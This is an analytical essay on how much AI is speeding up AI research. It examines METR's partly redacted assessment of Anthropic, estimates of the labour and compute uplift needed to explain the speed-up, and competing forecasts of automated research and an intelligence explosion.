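Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's text, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still report its main conclusions and list the kinds of evidence it had to leave out. According to Bot Mutiny, the omitted evidence includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

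Anthropic said that the missing information could help other developers to speed up. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published three weeks before the assessment, the company argued more generally that some information is commercially sensitive or useful to malicious people, so it lets outsiders study that information and publish their reasoned conclusions instead. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, agreed with many of METR's findings but acknowledged that the redactions made them harder to check.

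The arrangement is much better than a company's unsupported word, but readers still have to trust METR's judgement on the most important points. The figure of 1.9 was at least measured by a known method, but the figure of 80 per cent has almost no public support, because outsiders lack the estimate of algorithmic progress they would need to test it. METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so even full publication might not have settled the matter.

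Partway through the assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between safety and making models more capable. METR had not reached any conclusion on this. METR acknowledges that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticises redactions.

### The August risk report

METR also compared the redacted public version of Anthropic's August risk report with the private version. In the public version, Anthropic stated that AI had made research significantly faster but had not yet doubled its speed, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). The private version gave a central estimate of just below a twofold speedup, according to Brinsa. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but also considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated a 1.97-fold speedup in progress from one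 of the private indicators, but the public wording was also consistent with a much smaller speedup, such as 1.3-fold.

A factor of two matters because Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy uses it as a threshold. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), Anthropic meets the threshold when it observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause of the increase.

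In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the models the company had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, thinks the November findings show that Anthropic has crossed it. This reading is reasonable but not certain, because the rule refers to the fastest earlier rate of progress, while METR's comparison period includes Anthropic's slow stretch. Progress could therefore be twice as fast as in that period and still fall short of the threshold.

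### How much faster researchers must be working

Cotra argues that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have made researchers much more than twice as fast.

First, better algorithms are only one source of progress. Suppose that training compute and algorithmic efficiency had each been tripling every year, so that effective compute grew ninefold a year. Doubling that pace would fit two years of growth into one, an 81-fold increase. If training compute still only tripled, algorithms would have to improve 27-fold, which used to take three years. Cotra estimates that algorithmic progress would have to be about 2.5 to 3 times as fast, and widens the range to 2 to 3 because the size of the acceleration and AI's part in it are uncertain.

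Second, improving algorithms takes compute for experiments as well as researchers' labour. If labour and experimental compute matter equally and compute follows its old trend, doubling the speed of algorithmic progress takes four times as much labour, and tripling it takes nine times as much. These multiples are sensitive to how much weight labour is given, as the table shows.

| Weight of labour | Uplift needed for 2 times the algorithmic progress | Uplift needed for 3 times |
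|---|---|---|
| One third | 8-fold | 27-fold |
| 0.5 | 4-fold | 9-fold |
| 0.55 | 3.5-fold | 7.4-fold |

Third, faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the uplift has to keep rising to maintain the new pace. Cotra's rough figure is therefore ten, close to the 12 in Anthropic's Slack polls.

Jones's model, described earlier, provides a check on the third step, assuming a return to research of one and no duplicated work. If algorithmic progress has been twice as fast for six months, research effort must be about 3.5 times its former trend. With equal weights, the uplift to labour must then be 12-fold, which is again close to the poll results. After a full year at that pace, the required uplift would be 36-fold, far more than any survey reports.

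The agreement between ten and 12 is therefore less impressive than it looks, because small changes in the assumptions give very different answers. Cotra's figure is also hard to reconcile with code output. In Kwa's formula, a tenfold uplift from coding alone would require 100 times as much code. AI may now help a great deal with other work, or code output may have grown quickly since the spring. But the required uplift would be much smaller if researchers had more compute for their experiments than the old trend implied.

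### The part played by research compute

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, objects that METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, which is different from compute for experiments. Tadepalli argues that if AI lets researchers write and run more tests, chips for testing become more valuable, and a sensible company will buy or reassign more of them.

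Tadepalli uses Greenblatt's estimate that software progress is proportional to

labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

If AI makes researchers K times as productive and the price of compute stays constant, the company's best choice is to use K times as much research compute too. Progress then speeds up K-fold, with labour accounting for 55 per cent of the gain on a logarithmic scale and compute for 45 per cent. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026) applies this split to METR's figure of 80 per cent for AI's share of the acceleration. This lowers AI's share to 44 per cent and attributes 36 per cent to compute, while the remaining 20 per cent is still due to other causes.

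Some of the interviews support the idea. One Anthropic researcher told METR that code was no longer a bottleneck and that only ideas and compute were. OpenAI ran a record number of experiments per researcher in August, which also fits the idea, although the company also had more compute than before.

The weak assumption is that extra compute always costs the same. If each additional chip costs more than the last, the company will buy fewer chips, and more of the gain will come from AI. The table shows the result, using the same weights, for researchers who have become four times as productive.

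| Rise in the cost of an extra chip for each doubling of research compute | Increase in research compute | AI's share of the combined gain | AI's share of the whole acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4-fold | 55% | 44% |
| 1.5-fold | 2-fold | 72% | 57% |
| 2-fold | 1.6-fold | 78% | 62% |
| 2.5-fold | 1.5-fold | 81% | 64% |
| 4-fold | 1.3-fold | 85% | 68% |

Tadepalli accepts that constant costs are unlikely, but argues that AI's share of the combined gain reaches 80 per cent only if the cost of an extra chip rises about 2.5-fold with every doubling. The table's figures match this. They also show that most of the change happens early, since a rise of only 1.5-fold lifts AI's share of the whole acceleration from 44 to 57 per cent.

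The premium that Anthropic paid for short-term compute, and the rise in rental prices earlier in the year, show that extra compute has become more expensive. Anthropic's total supply also limits how much compute its research could have gained. Its spending on compute has been growing about fourfold a year, compared with roughly threefold for frontier developers in the past. If research kept the same share of the total, a year of faster growth would leave Anthropic with only a third more research compute than the old trend would have given it. In that case, AI's share of the acceleration would be about 60 per cent if researchers had become twice as productive, and 68 per cent if they had become four times as productive. Anthropic could have shifted chips from customers to research, but its revenue more than tripled between the first and third quarters, so it probably had few to spare.

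These figures are rough, because spending is not the same as compute and Anthropic's own earlier growth may have differed from the industry's. They suggest Tadepalli is right about the direction of the correction, but that 44 per cent is too low, at least with these weights. Giving compute more weight would help Tadepalli's case. If labour's weight were a third, which is closer to its share of developers' research costs, AI's share of the combined gain would be about 27 per cent under constant costs. According to Barlark, Tadepalli also finds that if researchers and compute are poor substitutes for each other, AI's share stays below 75 per cent even when the cost of an extra chip rises fourfold with each doubling.

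AI's share of the acceleration also depends on what counts as caused by AI. If Anthropic bought more chips for experiments because AI had made its researchers more productive, then without AI it would have had neither the uplift nor the extra chips. In that sense, METR's 80 per cent is defensible. Tadepalli's split instead estimates how much of the acceleration would remain if research compute stayed on its old trend. This is the relevant measure for a government considering limits on research compute, and Tadepalli thinks the result favours such limits.

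The software loop has to run on a fixed stock of chips, so the relevant question is how much AI speeds up algorithmic progress without extra compute. Suppose that progress at Anthropic has become 2.5 times as fast because researchers are 2.5 times as productive and have 2.5 times the usual compute. That productivity gain would match Kwa's central estimate, and a tenfold gain wouldn't be needed to explain the speed-up. Without the extra compute, the same gain would make algorithmic progress only about 1.7 times as fast.

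### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's figures measure activity more than results. In August 2026, its agents ran for 3.1 workdays for every workday of human labour, but nobody has shown that an agent's workday is worth as much as a person's. An agent can do several days of human work in a day, or spend the day on work no person would have thought worth doing. If the two were worth the same, OpenAI would have had about four times as much research labour as its human staff provided, and by Greenblatt's formula its software progress would have been 2.2 times as fast with the same compute.

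Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve results, by contrast, measure actual savings, but each covers only one small part of the work. Adding them up would not show whether Gemini models are improving faster than before, or how much Google's researchers gain from everyday use of AI. To find that out, an outsider would need scores for Google's released and unreleased models and the date its staff could first use each one, as METR had for Anthropic's models.

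## What forecasters predict and how compute enters their forecasts

AI has already sped up research at Anthropic, and forecasters disagree about how much further the speedup can go. Much of the disagreement comes from how they treat compute. Some assume it grows with spending, some hold it fixed to see what software alone could do, and others assume that progress slows as soon as growth in compute does. Progress in 2026 was faster than several forecasts from 2025 implied. No developer has fully automated research, so forecasts about what would follow remain untested.

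### Davidson's 2023 model

In 2023 Tom Davidson built a model in which AI's capability depends on effective compute. Spending on chips and research raises effective compute, which grows faster as AI gradually takes over tasks, including research. According to the blog Astral Codex Ten, Davidson predicted about three years between AI that can do 20 per cent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that can do all of them. He predicted significantly superhuman AI within another year.

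Davidson's best guess was that the step from 20 to 100 per cent would require 10,000 times as much effective compute. If effective compute grew tenfold a year, that would take four years. Davidson thought growth would probably exceed fivefold a year in this period and could reach 100-fold, which gives a range of two to almost six years. The fastest cases relied on developers quickly taking a larger share of the world's chips. Developers have less room to do so now that five of them probably use more than a third of all AI compute.

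The model also depends on an estimate of how much compute the final stage requires. Davidson's median was 10³⁶ operations with 2020 methods, which puts the 20 per cent stage at 10³². A recent frontier run uses about 10²⁶. If algorithmic efficiency has tripled every year since 2020, that run is equivalent to about 10²⁹ operations with 2020 methods, a thousandth of what the 20 per cent stage requires. If efficiency has grown tenfold a year, the run is equivalent to 10³², and models should be at that stage now. Davidson's median would prove too high if AI could do every job after training with the equivalent of far less than 10³⁶ operations, but nobody can apply this test precisely until the growth rate of efficiency is better known.

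### A simulation with no new chips

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Davidson and Houlden, begins where AI has taken over all the research at a developer. Each human researcher gives way to 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast, so the developer has 900 times as much research labour. Its compute stays constant from then on. The simulation draws four inputs at random from these ranges:

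| Input | Low | Median | High | Main basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 | small surveys and a simple formula |
| Return to research | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 | data on image recognition, with five adjustments |
| Room for improvement, in years of recent AI progress | 6 | 11 | 16 | comparison with human learning |
| Elasticity of research speed with respect to parallel labour | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 | assumed values |

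All four involve a lot of judgement. For the return to research, Davidson and Houlden start from the 1.4 measured for image recognition, raise it to 4 and then lower it to 3, for much the same reasons as Eth and Davidson. They then reduce it to 1.2 to account for the fixed scale of the hardware and for returns that tend to get worse over time. The room for improvement is even less certain, because it depends on guesses about how much more efficiently a machine could learn than a human brain does.

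In the simulation, there is about a 60 per cent chance that more than three years of AI progress happen in one year, and about a 20 per cent chance that more than ten years do. The chances of the same amounts happening in four months are about 40 and 10 per cent. Davidson and Houlden assume that half of recent progress came from compute, so matching three years of overall progress through software alone requires six years' worth of the usual software progress.

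The one-year results depend mainly on the initial speed-up. If software progress became six times as fast and stayed at that pace, a year would bring three years of overall progress. In the range that Davidson and Houlden chose, the initial speed-up has a 60 per cent chance of exceeding six and a 17 per cent chance of exceeding 20, the pace needed for ten years of progress. The one-year results would therefore be almost the same without feedback after the initial jump. Feedback matters much more over four months. Without it, the chances of three and ten years of progress in that time would be 21 per cent and zero.

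There is little evidence for the size of that jump. In one of the surveys, five researchers' estimates for overall progress ranged from twofold to 20-fold. The simulation also sets the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute at one, so research effort can grow without limit. With an elasticity of 0.7 and equal weights on labour and compute, effort could rise only fivefold, and three years of progress would not fit into one year. If software progress less than doubled in speed after a developer automated all its research, the outcome would fall outside the simulated range.

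In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) now considers both early automation and a later acceleration more likely. METR's findings at Anthropic count against the view that extra labour achieves almost nothing unless compute also grows faster. They don't rule out a milder bottleneck that caps progress at several times today's pace, and Davidson concludes that it "could still go either way".

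### What slower growth in compute would do

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, make nearly the opposite assumption. In their main model, only experimental compute improves algorithms, so extra labour has no effect and the software loop cannot start. If training and experimental compute grow at the same rate, then

growth of time horizon = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of research compute

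Here γ is the percentage by which the time horizon rises when training compute rises by 1 per cent, and λ/β is the return to research. If growth in compute halves, so does growth in the time horizon. With human researchers added to the model, growth in the time horizon still falls by about 45 per cent.

The rule holds only if γ stays constant. To test this, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. They estimated γ at about 0.45, so ten times the training compute raises the time horizon about 2.8-fold. The relationship was fairly steady over four orders of magnitude, but weakened somewhat for the largest models.

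They then applied the rule to OpenAI's own spending projections, in which growth in compute slows from about 2028. A model that succeeds half the time on tasks that take a person a month would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. For a model that succeeds on 80 per cent of those tasks, the delay would be seven years. The delays get longer if γ falls as models grow. For example, the delay for week-long tasks at 50 per cent reliability would rise from two years to seven.

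Progress in 2026 does not fit the rule well. Up to 2025, OpenAI's research compute and its models' time horizons grew at nearly the same rate. Time horizons now grow about tenfold a year, so under the rule, research compute should too. But Anthropic's spending on compute has grown only about fourfold a year, which would mean perhaps sixfold growth in computing power if prices had kept falling. This suggests that labour, including AI labour, matters more than the model assumes. Part of the gap may also come from changes to METR's tasks and from developers moving compute into reinforcement learning, a shift they can make only once or twice.

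A model's time horizon must double about 2.6 times to grow from 27 hours in November 2026 to a working month of 167 hours. That would happen around September 2027 at the present pace, or around the middle of 2028 at the old pace of one doubling every seven months. It would take until 2033 only if the doubling time exceeded two years. The clearest evidence against the rule would be time horizons that kept growing just as fast for a year or more after growth in research compute had slowed.

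*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the time-horizon trend, made the more moderate prediction that limits on compute would slow the trend somewhat, but that AI would automate a substantial part of AI research once time horizons reached tens of hours. The prediction about automation fits what METR found at Anthropic this autumn.

Forecasters expect datacentre capacity to grow more slowly than it has recently. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert predicts that the world's very large datacentres will have 92 gigawatts of capacity by the end of 2030, up from 36 in 2024. That is growth of 17 per cent a year. If compute per watt also rose 1.4-fold a year and AI's share of the capacity stayed the same, AI compute would grow only 1.6-fold a year. Sustaining the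 present 2.5-fold annual growth would require AI to use a much larger share of that capacity, or chips to improve faster.

### Surveys of experts and superforecasters

In a pilot survey with the Forecasting Research Institute, METR (2025) asked eight experts and ten superforecasters (people with outstanding forecasting records) how likely AI progress was to triple in speed. Tripling meant that effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The experts' median probability was 20 per cent and the superforecasters' was 8 per cent. Both groups thought that physical compute was unlikely to grow faster and that any acceleration would most likely come from better post-training.

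The last two-year period that could count begins in January 2027. By one measure, progress may already be close to the required pace. Growth on the Epoch Capabilities Index sped up by 90 per cent in April 2024, and METR's lower estimate for Anthropic is a further speed-up of 1.4 times since October 2025. Multiplied together, these give about 2.7 times the pace before April 2024. But this calculation combines an industry figure with one for a single company, and the survey asked about effective compute, as judged by an imaginary panel of experts. The pace would also have to last two years.

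If the acceleration happens, that will favour the experts' median forecast over the superforecasters' by 2.5 to one. Its absence would favour the superforecasters by only 1.15 to one, because both groups considered it unlikely. There were too few participants for either outcome to be strong evidence about experts in general.

A larger panel made a prediction that will be easier to check. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert gave even odds that by 2030 a model would succeed at 80 per cent of software tasks that take a person eight hours. The median superforecaster said 2028, and the median member of the public 2037. The success curve used earlier implies that a model with a time horizon of 27 hours already completes 80 per cent of seven-hour tasks. Models may therefore pass the eight-hour mark early in 2027, before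 all three dates.

### AI 2027 and its revisions

AI 2027, a detailed scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others published in April 2025, describes AI taking over AI research during 2027. Their supporting forecasts were much less definite. AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* (2025) gives Lifland's median date for a superhuman coder as 2027 by one method, with an 80 per cent interval that runs to 2039, and 2028 by another, with an 80 per cent interval that runs beyond 2050. A revision in May 2025 moved the 2027 median to 2029.

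Over the following months, the forecasters became more cautious. In December, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than before, mostly because of changes to the model rather than new evidence. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) then found that measurable progress had been about 65 per cent as fast as predicted. At that pace, the events the scenario places at the end of 2027 would happen around mid-2029.

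Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, reversed most of this in November, mainly because of METR's assessment of Anthropic. They took METR's figures to mean that AI had progressed 1.7 times as fast, which put it five months ahead of the scenario. If nobody deliberately slows down, they now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, roughly the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than the best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

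Most of their simple extrapolations put the superhuman researcher between July 2027 and the middle of 2028. Their main model gives a median of February 2027 when they keep only the simulated runs that match METR's estimate of 1.7. The February date deserves less trust because even the most aggressive version of the model had put the chance of an acceleration this large by November below 4 per cent. The matching runs are therefore outliers from a model whose forecast had just been badly wrong. METR's estimate also depends on its largely unpublished argument that AI caused 80 per cent of the acceleration. If AI caused 60 per cent, the estimate would be about 1.5.

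Compute matters less in AI 2027 than in many other forecasts. According to Forethought, researchers interviewed for the scenario thought their progress would be 40 per cent slower with a tenth of the compute. This gives compute a weight of 0.22 in the simple formula for research effort, about half of the 0.45 in Greenblatt's estimate. The new forecast will have failed if, at the end of 2027, the leading developers still depend on human researchers and have not chosen to slow down.

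### Clark's 60 per cent and Cotra's extrapolation

In *Automating AI Research*, Clark (2026) estimated in May that there is about a 60 per cent chance that a frontier model will be able to train its own successor without human help by the end of 2028, and a 30 per cent chance by the end of 2027. This is a forecast of automation and does not by itself imply that progress will keep accelerating.

Clark relies on the combined trend of many benchmarks. In one of Anthropic's tests, a model has to speed up a small training program. A person would need four to eight hours to make the program four times as fast. Claude Opus 4 made it 2.9 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it 52 times as fast in April 2026. Models did worse on PostTrainBench, in which agents try to improve small open models. The best agents scored 25 to 28 per cent, compared with 51 per cent for versions that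 human researchers had trained.

Clark accepts that AI cannot yet invent radically new ideas, but argues that it may not need to. In Clark's view, most progress comes from making a system larger, finding out what breaks and fixing it. The argument therefore depends on compute continuing to grow. If developers could no longer make their systems much larger, they would need more of the new ideas that AI has been worst at supplying.

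Clark did not expect full automation in 2026, so the fact that it has not happened yet is not evidence against the forecast. If it has not happened by the end of 2028, Clark would conclude that current technology has a fundamental deficiency that only human invention can fix. A shortage of chips could also explain the delay, so this conclusion would be justified only if compute had kept growing.

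Cotra suggested a faster timetable in November 2026. A naive extrapolation of Anthropic's recent acceleration leads to superintelligence within a year if AI keeps speeding up the researchers who improve it. By the earlier calculation, even a full year at twice the old pace would require a 36-fold uplift. If the uplift levelled off at tenfold or 12-fold during 2027 and compute didn't grow faster, the extrapolation would fail well before the year was over.

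Cotra's forecasts for 2026 show how a short burst of progress can mislead forecasters. In January, Cotra predicted a time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a range of about 15 to 40. In March, after Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours, Cotra considered that forecast much too low and, according to Clark, thought 100 hours was a reasonable expectation. By November, METR had measured up to 27 hours on its newer tasks, close to the January forecast. The comparison is approximate because the tasks differ.

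### Reasons to expect slower change

Lambert (2026), in *Lossy self-improvement*, agrees that AI is becoming central to its own development but expects progress to look more linear than exponential in hindsight. For self-improvement to become explosive, AI would have to keep producing better AI, with larger gains in each generation and no loss of efficiency along the way. Lambert expects friction to weaken all three conditions. A developer cannot remove this friction just by buying more compute and running more agents, because they also add repetition and waste.

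One source of friction is that agents are good at improving a single score, whereas the best researchers make many ideas work together. Lambert argues that most of the difficulty in post-training comes from gaining the last 1 to 3 per cent of performance, especially without making the model worse at other things. METR's NanoGPT study supports this concern, because some of the agents' gains worked only on the contest's exact target.

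"Linear" progress can still be very fast, since a steady gain of 14 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index corresponds to almost ninefold yearly growth in effective compute. Anthropic's faster pace since October 2025 is some evidence against Lambert's argument, though progress could be linear again after this one increase. Further increases in pace in 2027 and 2028, across a wide range of work, would be much harder to reconcile with the argument.

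Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that the speed of human and organisational change will limit AI's effects on society more than capability will. In medicine, for example, AI may find new drugs sooner, but clinical trials still take years. More chips would not shorten a trial, although better simulations and changes to regulation might. If businesses are slow to reorganise their work around AI, they will have less reason to buy more of it, which would weaken the revenue loop.

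A similar disagreement appeared in METR's pilot survey. The experts gave a median chance of more than 18 per cent to each of several extreme events, such as world energy use doubling or halving in a year, while the superforecasters gave less than 0.5 per cent. A gap remained when both groups were asked to assume a threefold acceleration. Many of the superforecasters' doubts were about physical barriers and human intervention.

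Kapoor and colleagues also doubt that success on easily checked tasks shows how close AI is to automating research. In their first test of open-ended research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers that frontier agents produced. The team plans to repeat the test with newer models, and if reviewers accepted most of those papers, this part of the team's argument would be much weaker. Their broader claim would be in doubt if hospitals, courts and ordinary businesses changed how they work within a year or two of AI becoming able to do the work.
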